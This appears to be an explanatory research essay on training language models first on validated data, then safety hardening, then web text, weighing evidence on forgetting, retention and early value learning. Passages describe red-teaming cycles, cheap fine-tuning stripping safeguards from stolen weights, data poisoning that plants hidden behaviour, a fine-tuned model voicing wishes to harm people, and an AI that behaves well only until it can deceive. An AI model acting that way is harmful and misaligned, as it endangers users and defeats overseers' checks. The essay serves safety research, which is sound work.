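# Training a model on validated data, hardening it, then resuming on web-scale text: the rationale and the evidence

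## The three-phase pipeline and how it differs from ordinary training

Developers of large language models usually train on web text first and on curated and safety-related data last. The three-phase pipeline reverses this order. In the validated phase, the model trains only on checked or curated data, and the developers then pause training to save and test it. In the hardening phase, the model goes through repeated rounds of training on a separate curated set, which should make safe behaviour hold under pressure. In the web phase, training resumes on a large public corpus, which supplies most of what the finished model knows. The developers hope that behaviour the model learns early will shape how it learns the rest.

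### How training works

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next. Over N tokens the loss is

loss = −(1/N) × the sum of log p(token | all earlier tokens)

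so it falls as the model puts more probability on what the text really contained. In one run of 7.1 trillion tokens, which the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) documents, the loss ended near 1.7. That corresponds to a typical probability of about 18% for the right token.

After each batch of text, a procedure called the optimizer shifts every weight a little in the direction that would have lowered the loss. The usual choice, AdamW, keeps two running averages for each weight: one of the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to that weight) and one of the gradient's square. It then moves the weight by roughly

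learning rate × average gradient ÷ √(average squared gradient)

These averages are the optimizer state. A checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved at one moment, may or may not include the optimizer state.

The learning rate sets the size of each update to the weights, and developers vary it over a run on a schedule. In the Instella-MoE run, which followed a common pattern, the rate climbed for 2,000 updates to a peak of 0.0004, stayed there for most of the run, and fell to a tenth of the peak at the end. A high rate speeds up learning, but it can also overwrite what the weights already encode.

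### The usual order

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an ordinary recipe in unusual detail, since the Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints along with the finished models. The 7-billion-parameter model was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text. Midtraining added 100 billion tokens, combining the best pretraining data with mathematics, code, question answering and some instruction-following examples. Another 50 billion tokens, including many long documents, taught the model to handle longer inputs. Post-training then turned the text predictor into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. Pretraining made up about 97.5% of the tokens before post-training.

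Other developers divide the work similarly. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on another open family of models, describes development as a sequence of stages, each starting from the previous stage's checkpoint. The terms vary more than the practice does. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, define midtraining as a phase that mixes in higher-quality data, often in instruction format, at the end of pretraining. Wolfe (2026), in *Notes on Midtraining*, points out that this overlaps with "continued pretraining", which usually means specializing a finished model. The web phase is mechanically also continued pretraining, but it moves from narrow data to general data.

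In this sequence, safety work comes before and after pretraining. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical case. The developers filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data. After pretraining, they trained a separate safety model from the pretrained checkpoint, then distilled its behaviour and that of a model trained for capability into the final model. Deliberate training in safe behaviour therefore began only after the model had been trained on web text.

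### The three phases, step by step

Suppose the validated phase uses 50 billion tokens, hardening 1 billion and the web phase 10 trillion. The web figure is realistic, since *K2-Horizon* reports about 22 trillion pretraining tokens even for its smaller models. The last column of the table uses the batch size of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model, about 4.2 million tokens per update.

| Phase | Tokens | Share of training | Weight updates |
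|---|---|---|---|
| Validated | 50 billion | 0.5% | about 11,900 |
| Hardening | 1 billion | 0.01% | about 240 |
| Web | 10 trillion | 99.5% | about 2.4 million |

A real hardening phase would probably use smaller batches and so make more updates, but its share of the text would be the same. That share, about one token in ten thousand, has to change the model in a way that the other phases do not erase.

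"Validated" can mean several things. Ordinary corpora are already heavily filtered. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion web documents and kept 38.7 billion after the first filters, which mostly removed pages that were too short, too long, too repetitive or not in English. None of those filters checked whether a page was true. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard in *Safety Pretraining*. They trained a safety classifier on 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4 and used it to filter 600 billion tokens. They also rewrote harmful pages with added context and converted harmful prompts into dialogues that end in refusal. *Baichuan 2* (2023), the report on a Chinese model, instead describes selecting several million pages from hundreds of reputable sites, on subjects such as law, policy and traditional virtues. At a thousand tokens a page, that would be a few billion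 tokens, well short of 50 billion. People could not check the rest by hand, since one person reading full-time would need more than a thousand years to read the validated set. At this scale, validation has to mean a classifier plus spot checks, so the model will also be trained on pages the classifier wrongly accepts.

A model trained on safe data can still behave unsafely. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that models generalized unsafe behaviours from safe data and acted on them, and that filtering and rewriting alone did not prevent this.

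At the end of the validated phase, the developers freeze the model, meaning they stop training and keep one checkpoint fixed for testing. This is different from parameter freezing, in which researchers lock some weights while the others continue training. The pipeline does not include parameter freezing by default. Every weight can change again once training resumes, so the freeze alone does not protect what the model has learned. The checkpoint is useful because developers can measure it, return to it, and start several runs from it.

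Testing a model this early is difficult. Ettinger and colleagues note that models trained with little compute can score at chance on mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. For small development runs (up to 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens), they therefore measured how much probability the model gave to the correct answer. A model trained on only 50 billion validated tokens would probably need a similar test. It also wouldn't have learned to answer requests. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested such base models by giving them the beginning of a harmful prompt and checking whether they would complete it. The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests with which a model complies. A low rate at the freeze can be misleading, because the model may fail to give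 dangerous instructions only because it can't write coherently. A grader would have to score the attempt to comply separately from the quality of the result.

Hardening then proceeds in cycles. The developers look for prompts that make the model misbehave, write better responses to them, train on the new examples, and test again with attacks the model has not seen. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) lists typical contents of a curated safety set: prompts from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), sample refusals, and dialogues that follow a written policy. Retesting should also cover harmless requests, since a model can reach an attack success rate of zero by refusing everything.

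*Baichuan 2* describes a real effort of this kind. Ten annotators with a background in internet security wrote the first safety prompts, covering six attack types and more than 100 categories, and the team built about 1,000 training examples from them. The experts then guided 50 contractors in attacking the resulting model, which produced 200,000 attack prompts. The developers generated responses at different levels of safety and used small amounts of further annotated data to address particular weak spots. If each prompt and response together took 500 tokens, the collection would total 100 million tokens, a tenth of the hardening budget in the table. But Baichuan's developers did this after pretraining, when the model had already learned a great deal. The same loop may not work as well on a model trained on only 50 billion tokens, which may not be able to interpret an attacker's request.

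### What resuming requires

To start the web phase, the developers load the hardened weights and decide what to do with the optimizer state. For example, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) resumed training the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an earlier Allen Institute model, from the end of pretraining. It loaded both the weights and AdamW's averages, but reset the update counter and the position in the data to zero. In its language-model experiments, *Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025) instead reset the optimizer state between datasets, as developers commonly do when starting from downloaded weights.

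This choice probably matters little over a long web phase. With the AdamW settings in the Instella-MoE run, the averages mostly cover only the last ten or twenty updates, and the web phase has millions. The risk is in the first few steps, because when the averages start empty, AdamW moves almost every weight by the full learning rate, however small the gradient. That is a good reason to raise the rate gradually.

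The learning rate is a harder problem. It has usually decayed to a low value by the end of a phase, and the model would learn slowly from 10 trillion tokens at that rate, so the developers have to raise it again. This is routine in midtraining. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model finished pretraining at a rate of 0.00003 and began midtraining at about 0.0002, seven times higher, with no warm-up. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a gentler restart, with a linear warm-up over 2,000 updates. At the batch size in the table, that warm-up would use about 8 billion tokens, eight times as many as the whole hardening phase.

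Raising the learning rate can worsen catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning when a network trains on new data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) measured this in very small models (6 million parameters) trained on English to a fixed loss, then on Spanish to a fixed loss, at various learning rates. A lower rate in the Spanish stage preserved more of the English. *TiC-LM* (2025), a benchmark for keeping models current with new web crawls, provides similar evidence. The best peak rate for each later round was 30 times lower than the rate for the initial pretraining.

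The pipeline can hardly use such a low learning rate. *TiC-LM* attributes its low rate to small, frequent training rounds. The web phase here is 200 times the size of the validated phase and has to supply most of the model's knowledge, so it presumably needs a rate close to that of ordinary pretraining. Training at that rate would expose the hardened behaviour to the worst forgetting, unless the developers add replay (mixing some earlier data into the later phase) or another protection.

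A different schedule could avoid part of the jump in learning rate. Most of the *K2-Horizon* runs held the rate constant to the end of pretraining and averaged the final checkpoints instead of decaying the rate. Developers could likewise test an averaged copy of the model at the freeze while the run itself stayed at its high rate. Hardening would still have to happen at that rate, or at a lower one followed by a jump.

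### Measuring what survives

Retention is the share of the advantage gained from hardening that remains after later training. Measuring it takes two models, the hardened one and a control without hardening, each tested before and after the web phase. In terms of attack success rates,

retention = (control after − hardened after) ÷ (control before − hardened before)

Suppose that before the web phase the control complies with 60% of harmful requests and the hardened model with 10%, a gap of 50 points. If the rates after the web phase are 70% and 45%, the gap has shrunk to 25 points, so retention is 0.5.

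The control needs the same web phase because web text changes behaviour with or without hardening. It makes a model more capable of complying, and it may contain many examples of AI systems refusing. For example, if the hardened model complies with 10% of harmful requests both before and after the web phase, while the control drops from 60% to 15%, retention is only 0.1. The web phase alone reduced the control's compliance nearly as much as hardening had reduced the other model's. Without the control, hardening would appear to have survived intact.

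A fair control starts from the same frozen checkpoint and trains on the same web tokens in the same order, with the same learning-rate schedule and the same treatment of the optimizer. Ideally, it also trains on 1 billion tokens of ordinary validated text while the other model is hardened. Any post-training before the final test must also match. Even then, if hardening initially gained only two points, the ratio's denominator is so small that noise will dominate the result.

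Training a 32-billion-parameter model through two web phases of 10 trillion tokens each would cost about $7 million, based on the hardware figures in *Olmo 3* and the $2 per GPU-hour it assumes.

### The claims behind the pipeline, and who has tested them

The case for the pipeline rests on four claims, each of which could fail while the others hold:

1. Validated data is a good start. The comparison is with a model that spends its first 50 billion tokens on ordinary web text.
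2. Hardening works at that point, on a model that still knows little.
3. The effects of hardening survive the web phase, as retention measures.
4. The result beats hardening at the end, with the same effort applied to a model that has already read the web.

Only the last claim would give a developer a reason to change the usual order, and high retention does not establish it. A model might keep almost all the effect of hardening through the web phase and still be less safe than one that received the same billion tokens last. Testing this does not require a third web phase. Once the control has finished its web phase, the developers can harden a copy of it and compare that copy with the model hardened before its web phase.

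No published study appears to have run all three phases. Sam and colleagues came closest. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, and in some runs they used only safe data for the first 20% or 60% of training. This resembles a validated phase, but it is a far larger share of the total than the 0.5% in the table. They then added rewritten harmful text and refusal dialogues and kept them in the mix until the end of pretraining. They did not run a separate hardening cycle or a long stretch of web text without safety data, so their results cannot show whether hardening would last through such a stretch.

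The survey *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025) might make this research seem further along than it is. It describes a "safety-aware curriculum" in which a model trains first on a safe corpus and riskier text is added gradually, and it reports that experiments favour this order over ordinary pretraining. One of the three works it cites for the method is *Safety Pretraining*, but Sam and colleagues, among them Maini, write that all earlier work on safety pretraining, including that study, applied its interventions from the start of training.

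Other writers have proposed early alignment without testing it. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) call for developers to start adding values before a model's core capabilities are in place. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Proposal: Align Systems Earlier In Training*, suggests an experiment: train for a substantial time from an early checkpoint, then try to undo the alignment to see whether starting early makes it harder to remove. The author estimated that the smaller preliminary experiments cost a couple of hundred dollars a run, and could not afford to keep repeating them.

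## The arguments for and against teaching values before web text

Most people who argue for teaching values early want the teaching to continue throughout training. The three-phase pipeline teaches values first and then, unless developers add replay, trains the model on trillions of tokens without further teaching of values. Arguments for starting early therefore don't necessarily support the pipeline.

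### Stolen weights

The LessWrong proposal to align systems earlier in training starts from the risk of theft. Its author expects leaks and espionage to keep whoever builds artificial general intelligence from holding it secret for long. Because safety training usually comes last, a thief who copies the weights late in pretraining gets a capable model with no safeguards. The author concludes that a model should refuse malicious requests at every stage of training, and that developers need a process that never produces an unaligned system on the way to an aligned one.

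The proposed design trains the model in two modes. In Mode 1 it continues ordinary text, as in pretraining, and in Mode 2 it responds to instructions and carries out tasks. Conventional training finishes Mode 1 before starting Mode 2. The proposed design would run them together, starting Mode 2 early, though probably not at the first token. A technique such as Constitutional AI, in which a model critiques and revises answers against written principles, would put the values into the Mode 2 examples. Nearly all the knowledge would come from Mode 1.

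The model would have to behave differently in the two modes and still carry knowledge from one to the other. The author doubts that mixing assistant dialogues into web text would help much on its own, because the model could treat them as more text to continue. The design therefore adds an output at every token that estimates the current mode. Special tokens could mark the mode instead, but an attacker might delete them.

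The author calls the goal "embedded alignment", meaning alignment that nobody can undo without significant, preferably prohibitive, resources. An earlier version of the idea separated a weak form, which cheap fine-tuning can remove, from a strong form, which costs about as much to remove as training a new model. The author later doubted that the distinction was worth making, since individuals can now fine-tune large models for a few hundred dollars.

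Most of the experiments the author asked for are small:

- Fine-tune an existing model to recognise its mode, then repeat this on checkpoints from the middle of training to see how early the ability appears.
- Plant an invented fact, such as zebras having six legs, in Mode 1 text only, and ask about it in Mode 2.
- Swap the colours in a body of text and see how much of it a model needs before it treats bananas as red.
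- Use the recorded order of the training data to compare how hard it is to reverse facts from early and late samples.

The author admitted that such tests would be weaker evidence about values than the longer run from an early checkpoint, which the post also proposes.

One objection to the theft argument is that a thief who has the weights can also train them. The author concedes that very light fine-tuning might remove the guardrails no matter how early alignment began. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) later found evidence for this concern in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, where they trained finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples with no harmful purpose. Compliance with direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and models that had trained on value-laden text from the first token had no clear protection. A thief who deliberately trained a model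 to be harmful would presumably raise compliance further.

The theft argument also fits the pipeline badly. A thief would want the frozen model least of all the checkpoints, because it knows so little. The model becomes worth stealing during the web phase, when safety training has stopped. In the example with 1 billion hardening tokens and 10 trillion web tokens, a model stolen a tenth of the way through the web phase would have trained on 1 trillion tokens since hardening, a thousand times as many as during it. Developers who want every checkpoint to be safe would have to measure how well the model retains its values throughout the web phase, or keep teaching them.

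### Raising a model instead of training it

Aydin and colleagues argue that developers put capability first because early models were too limited for alignment to matter much. When it did matter, developers kept their existing training procedure and added corrections at the end. But in their view, pretraining gives a model most of its patterns of reasoning, along with whatever values the corpus contains, and post-training then adds only a thin layer that a clever prompt can get past. They would prefer to tie values to knowledge and skill so closely that nobody could easily use one without the other. They compare this with nuclear engineering, where disasters such as Chernobyl pushed designers away from relying on external safety devices and towards reactors that are safe by design.

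To get there, they would have an existing aligned model, the teacher, rewrite the corpus, and train the new model only on the result. A novel would be presented as the experience of someone reading it. Facts about forestry might come from a kind grandfather who also talks about stewardship. The material would run from simple to complex, with definitions of honesty early on, historical cases of corruption in the middle, and dilemmas from journalism, medicine and law towards the end. They argue that shallow values would be enough in the teacher, because nobody would be attacking it while it wrote.

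Aydin and colleagues' plan has no web phase. They want to replace raw web text, which supplies nearly all of the pipeline's tokens.

They acknowledge that customers might miss a neutral base model that could be adapted to any purpose, although they doubt that an unaligned base model was ever neutral. They also acknowledge that developers would have to choose the values before training began, and that someone would have to rewrite terabytes or petabytes of text.

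Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, object that model raising leaves open how anyone could inspect or check the values it conveys. They are sympathetic to the idea, which they trace to Alan Turing's 1950 suggestion that one might build a child-like machine and educate it. They propose writing selected values as explicit properties with priorities that a program can compare. Suppose an attacker asks where someone is. Telling the truth would violate protection of life, with priority 100, while lying would violate truthfulness, with priority 50. The program selects the lie but still records it as a violation. Developers could run such checks at the freeze and again after the web phase. However, the checks depend on each conversation first being translated into the right labels. If a manipulative message is labeled honest, the program will approve it.

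Minder and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote Model Raising, tested a lighter version of the plan. They kept the original text of the web documents and added short first-person reflections, based on a written constitution, to about a tenth of them. Models that trained on these reflections throughout pretraining made better choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas than models that saw them only at the end, but they were no better at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The jailbreak result raises a doubt about the pipeline, because hardening is mainly meant to improve that kind of resistance.

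### The characters a model learns

A third argument rests on a theory of what post-training does. Pretraining text comes from and describes many people. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that to predict this text well, a model has to learn to simulate those people, including their beliefs, aims and ways of speaking. Post-training then selects and refines one of these simulated characters, or personas, as the assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves. On this account, the characters available in pretraining limit what post-training can produce.

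Some odd experimental results make more sense on this view. When researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, it began to say in unrelated conversations that it wanted to harm people. A person who slips vulnerabilities into code is more likely to be malicious, so the training had made a malicious character more probable. Training on the same answers did not have this broad effect when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Descriptions alone can apparently shape an assistant too. After researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German, the model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, although it had never trained on an example of this.

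Marks and colleagues therefore recommend adding stories and other descriptions of admirable AI systems to pretraining or to a separate midtraining stage, so that models have better characters to draw on. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Pretraining* that extra documents about aligned AI behaviour reduced misalignment.

Marks and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain how complete the theory is. In one test, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a task the assistant prefers and a harmful one it avoids. The model gave a probability of 88% to the side that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other, while the underlying base model typically gave each side about 50%. Post-training had therefore affected what the model wrote even when it was not writing the assistant's part. Marks and colleagues also think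 that much heavier post-training could make the theory less accurate.

Good role models present a further difficulty, because a story in which an AI system behaves well is consistent with both a good character and a deceptive one that has not yet had a chance to misbehave. Adding stories in which the system passes up many such chances over many years makes deception less plausible but does not rule it out.

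### Present throughout, or taught first and then left

None of these arguments gives a clear reason to stop teaching values once the web phase begins.

| Design | When the model trains on material chosen to teach values |
|---|---|
| The LessWrong proposal | From early in pretraining to the end |
| Aydin and colleagues | From the first token to the last |
| Minder and colleagues | In about 10% of documents throughout pretraining, then in post-training |
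| Sam and colleagues | From 0%, 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining to its end, then in post-training |
| Three-phase pipeline without replay | Before the web phase only |

The persona account shows the gap most clearly. Marks and colleagues discuss a strict version in which fine-tuning works like updating on evidence, with each example making some hypotheses about the assistant more likely and others less. If all of training worked this way, as exact Bayesian updating, the order of the evidence would not affect the final probabilities. The billion tokens of hardening would then have the same effect at the beginning, in the middle or at the end.

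Real training does depend on order, and Marks and colleagues think the strict version is somewhat too strong. But the best-known effect of order is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses some of what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. Putting values first is justified only if early training changes how the model learns from later text, and if this effect outweighs the forgetting. Minder and colleagues cite several studies that suggest training is path-dependent in this sense. This is the main assumption behind the pipeline, and the case for continuous teaching depends on it much less.

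If front-loading worked, it would remove the need to replay safety data during the web phase. In their chemistry experiment, Minder and colleagues brought compliance back down to about 2% by replaying 3,000 safety examples, or 5% of the new data. At the same rate, a 10-trillion-token web phase would need 500 billion tokens of safety data, equivalent to repeating the hardening set 500 times. A much lower rate might be enough, but it would be better to need no replay at all.

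### Whether a young model can learn values

A rule against helping someone hurt another person is useless to a model that has no representation of harm or intent. Sam and colleagues mention a related worry, that safety training might degrade a model's abilities if it starts before the model has learned basic linguistic structure. Their runs showed no such damage. Models with safety interventions from the first token averaged 37.2% on seven capability benchmarks, compared with 36.1% for models trained only on safe text.

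*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examines when moral distinctions appear in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model by applying linear probes to its training checkpoints. Linear probes are simple classifiers that try to predict a property from a model's internal activations. By update 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, a probe could tell sentences containing morally loaded words, such as "betrayed", from sentences containing neutral ones, such as "greeted". A harder test kept the action fixed and changed the context, so that someone lied to her parents either to protect her brother or to humiliate him. Probes began to separate these cases at around update 5,000, or roughly 10 billion tokens.

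Representations of character traits also appear early in pretraining. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, searched checkpoints of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model for directions in its activations that correspond to traits such as evil or sycophancy. Adding such a direction while the model writes strengthens the trait. They found usable directions within the first 0.22% of pretraining, about 13 billion tokens, and those directions could still steer the finished assistant. Traits developed at very different rates, with evil close to full strength by about 12 billion tokens and humour barely emerging by the end of pretraining.

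On these figures, a validated phase of 50 billion tokens is long enough for a model to learn at least rudimentary moral concepts. I would not claim more than that, because both models learned from broad mixtures made up mostly of ordinary web text.

A validated corpus of reference works and model dialogues might teach moral concepts more slowly than web text does, or leave some out. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that all seven base models in its sample distinguished five kinds of moral concern, and attributes this to prediction over web-scale text alone. The models needed no deliberate teaching, but they did have web text to learn from. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present in a model's activations, not that the model uses it when writing.

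### The limits of validated text

A model that has never trained on harmful text may fail to recognise it. The LessWrong author argues that a model has to know about violence before it can avoid it, and Sam and colleagues found that pretraining on safe text alone produced the least safe base models. The pipeline partly addresses this problem, because the hardening set contains attack prompts and the web phase includes plenty of harmful material. But the web phase presents that material without comment. Minder and colleagues ran a classifier on their web-based mixture, and it marked 5.5% of the tokens as harmful. At that rate, a 10-trillion-token web phase would contain about 550 billion harmful tokens, 550 times the size of the hardening set.

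Developers could include some of this material earlier, since a harmful page could pass validation if it came with an explanation of what is wrong with it. Minder and colleagues attached reflections to both harmful and harmless documents. When they tried only one kind in smaller models, the models were worse at following the constitution and resisting jailbreaks.

Validated text is also scarce. Minder and colleagues cite estimates that the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computing power for pretraining roughly quadruples, and carefully checked text is only a small part of that supply. This scarcity seems to favour the pipeline, which needs 50 billion checked tokens, over rewriting an entire corpus, but adding reflections to web text would also keep values present throughout and take fewer resources than rewriting it. The reflections averaged 53 tokens each and added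 2.7 billion tokens to a 500-billion-token run. At the same density, a 10-trillion-token web phase would need about 54 billion tokens of reflections, close to the size of the whole validated phase. A developer with the resources for one probably has the resources for the other, although a model would have to write the reflections and would sometimes misjudge the documents.

### What the freeze offers

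Two further arguments concern the frozen checkpoint. The first is that developers can audit it more easily than a finished model. It has as many weights, but it learned everything from about 51 billion tokens of text that the developers selected. If it behaves strangely, they can search that text for the pages that caused it.

Marks and colleagues give some reason for optimism about such audits. If the persona account is right, dangerous behaviour should come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, which the model should represent much as it does in the characters it has read about. Auditors could then build detectors for a list of such traits. Moskvoretskii and colleagues were able to steer a finished assistant with directions from very early checkpoints, so some of the tools built at the freeze might still work later.

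The second argument concerns poisoning, in which an attacker plants text that trains hidden behaviour into a model. Anyone can publish a web page, so developers cannot fully trust a large public corpus. A checkpoint from before the web phase gives them a cleaner model to compare with a suspect one, and a place to restart training. An ordinary run has early checkpoints too, but those come from a model already trained on web text.

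However, a clean start does not stop the model from learning a planted behaviour later, and restarting means repeating almost all of the training. The checkpoint is also only as trustworthy as its validation. An attacker who knows how the classifier works could write pages that pass it, and if another model generated part of the corpus, the corpus may contain that model's faults.

The audit argument has a similar weakness, because the audited model would still go through some 2.4 million more updates. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared the earliest persona directions with their final versions and found a cosine similarity of about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. That is far higher than chance would produce in a space with thousands of dimensions, but it leaves an angle of more than 70 degrees between the early and final directions.

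An early audit could also miss values the model has learned. In experiments by Minder and colleagues, early reflections gave an advantage in moral dilemmas only after post-training on examples in a matching style. Tests on the frozen model before such post-training might therefore show little difference between a good validated phase and a poor one.

The choice of measure also matters. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned models on three kinds of text: moral stories, bare statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and general text with no moral content. Probe accuracy was between 74% and 75% for all three. But when Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations, the model trained on bare statements was fragile at 10 of its 16 layers, compared with 6 or 7 for the others. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would have missed this difference. Even the noise test might not predict retention,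 because adding noise to activations is different from training on trillions of web tokens. To find out, auditors would have to repeat their tests during the web phase, when they can no longer trace the model's behaviour to a corpus they have checked.

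## What theory predicts about behaviour learned early

The way models learn gives reasons to expect that hardened behaviour will be partly forgotten and partly survive. In the simplest form of training, called gradient descent, each update is

new weights = current weights − learning rate × gradient(current weights, current batch)

Once the web phase begins, no hardening example appears in this formula. Hardening can affect later training only through the weights it produced (and, for a few updates, through AdamW's running averages). The loss covers only the current batch, so it does not rise when the model gets worse at refusing. If changing a weight improves the prediction of web text, the optimizer changes it, even if refusals depended on that weight.

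Training on a batch moves the weights only in directions that alter the model's predictions on that batch. In a large model, web training may barely move the weights in some directions, so changes that hardening made along those directions can persist.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has two weights and outputs w1·x1 + w2·x2. The input x1 is 1 when the text contains a harmful request, and x2 is 1 when the request comes in an assistant context, such as a chat. An output of 1 means refusing, and 0 means continuing the text as a web page would. If the model is trained on squared error, each update changes a weight in proportion to the error times that weight's input.

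Hardening starts from weights of (0, 0) and trains the model on the input (1, 1) with a target of 1. The two inputs are equal, so both weights grow at the same rate and stop at (0.5, 0.5), where the output is 1. The model now refuses, but half of the refusal comes from the request and half from the context, because the two always appear together in the hardening data.

Web training then uses the input (1, 0), which represents a harmful request in ordinary text with no assistant present, and a target of 0. The output on this input starts at 0.5, so training lowers w1 to 0. The other weight doesn't change because its input is 0. The weights end at (0, 0.5), so the output on the hardened input falls from 1 to 0.5. A control without hardening would stay at (0, 0) and output 0, so retention is 0.5.

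Training on both examples together instead brings the weights to (0, 1), because the web example requires w1 = 0 and the hardening example requires w1 + w2 = 1. Web-only training afterwards does not change them, because the web example no longer produces any error.

| Training | Final weights | Output on web input (target 0) | Output on hardened input (target 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening, then web | (0, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |
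| Web, then hardening | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both together | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Both together, then web | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

The two sequential orders have the same total error and differ only in which example it affects. Hardening last keeps the full refusal but worsens behaviour on ordinary text. Alternating between the two examples gradually removes the error. After one, two and three rounds of hardening followed by web training, the output on the hardened input is 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875.

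The result also depends on how strongly the input marks the assistant context. If x2 equals a instead of 1, hardening stops at weights of (1, a)/(1 + a²), and web training again removes the first weight. Retention is then a²/(1 + a²), which is 10% for a marker a third as strong as the request and 90% for one three times as strong. This partly supports the LessWrong proposal's separate modes, since a model that clearly distinguishes assistant contexts from web text can keep more of its refusals through web training.

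*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) works out the general case for linear models that have more weights than any one task can determine. Training on a task until the error is zero moves the weights to the nearest point that fits the task, which is a projection. Forgetting is the error that later projections reintroduce on earlier tasks. When a model learns two tasks once each, it is guaranteed to forget nothing, whatever the targets, only if every angle between the two sets of inputs is 0 or 90 degrees, which in effect means that the inputs overlap completely or not at all along each direction. By the paper's formula, forgetting after a single pass is worst at 45 degrees, the angle between (1, 1) and (1, 0).

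Complete overlap is harmless here only because Evron and colleagues assume that a single set of weights can fit every task. If web text shows people complying in the same contexts where hardening taught the model to refuse, no such weights exist, and the model learns to comply from the later data.

They also show that a long enough sequence of tasks, each learned once, can make a model forget almost everything, even when consecutive tasks are very similar. If the tasks repeat, in a fixed cycle or in random order, forgetting shrinks towards zero. A web phase without replay is more like the single pass, while interleaving is more like the random order.

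One result favours putting hardening first. *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks* (2025) reports that image classifiers did better when they learned tasks from least to most typical than in the reverse order or the average random order. Training on a small, unusual hardening set before a broad web corpus fits that rule. But the rule optimizes performance over all the tasks, so performance on the first could still drop sharply.

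### What the example leaves out

The most important omission is weight decay. At each update, AdamW shrinks all the weights it applies to slightly, including those that get no gradient from the data. With a learning rate of 0.0004, the peak in the Instella-MoE run, and a weight decay of 0.1, a common setting, each update removes 0.004% of such a weight. After the 2.4 million updates of the web phase, less than one part in 10⁴⁰ would remain. Even at a tenth of that learning rate, less than 0.01% would remain.

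The good outcome in the example, the weights (0, 1), therefore also survives web-only training only if there is no weight decay. Weight decay makes w2 drift towards zero unless later data keeps reinforcing it.

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, build on the observation that AdamW's weights are in effect a moving average of past updates. An update's direct share in the final weights is its learning rate times the weight decay, multiplied by (1 − learning rate × weight decay) for each later update. They measured the loss of finished models, with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters, on each batch of training text in the order it was trained on. The models did about as well on early batches as on text they had never trained on. They also inserted 5 billion tokens of code at one of ten points in a 50-billion-token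 run. The final model handled code best when the code came at the point where models generally retained their training text best, which was well into the run.

That measures how well models fit text, but behaviour could last longer than the model's fit to the text that taught it. Early data can also change what the model learns later, even after the data's direct influence has faded.

Two other simplifications in the example could bias its prediction in either direction. First, real web text includes conversations with AI systems, so x2 is not always 0 in the web phase, and those conversations might reinforce refusals or undermine them. Second, the example's inputs are fixed, whereas a neural network keeps revising the internal features it learns. A weight that still holds a refusal does little to preserve the behaviour if the feature it multiplies now represents something else. Moskvoretskii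 and colleagues' early and late persona directions, for instance, were more than 70 degrees apart.

### Critical learning periods

The best-known evidence that early training can matter out of proportion to its length comes from image classifiers. In animals, a critical period is a window early in life when abnormal input does lasting damage. For example, a cataract in infancy can leave poor vision even after surgery. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) looked for the same effect in neural networks. They blurred the training images for some number of epochs (passes through the dataset), then trained on sharp images for another 160. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final network was much less accurate, with up to three times the usual error. In a second test, they blurred the images for 40 epochs, starting at different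 points in training. The network was most sensitive around epoch 30, and a late blur did little or no harm.

Networks recovered fully from other early disruptions, such as training on upside-down images or shuffled labels. Even replacing the images with random noise did less harm than blurring them. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network learns nothing about images from noise, but learns from blurred images that fine detail does not exist.

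"Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks" uses Fisher information, a measure of how much a network's output changes when its weights change slightly, to explain why early training on blurred images has lasting effects. The paper summarises Fisher information as the average squared length of the gradient of log p(label | image), with labels drawn from the network's predictions. This value rose steeply early in training and then fell, even as accuracy kept improving, and sensitivity to blur followed the same curve. After the fall, a network could no longer redistribute information among its layers. Networks trained on blurred images for too long relied on their upper layers, and their middle layers stayed underdeveloped even after training switched to sharp images.

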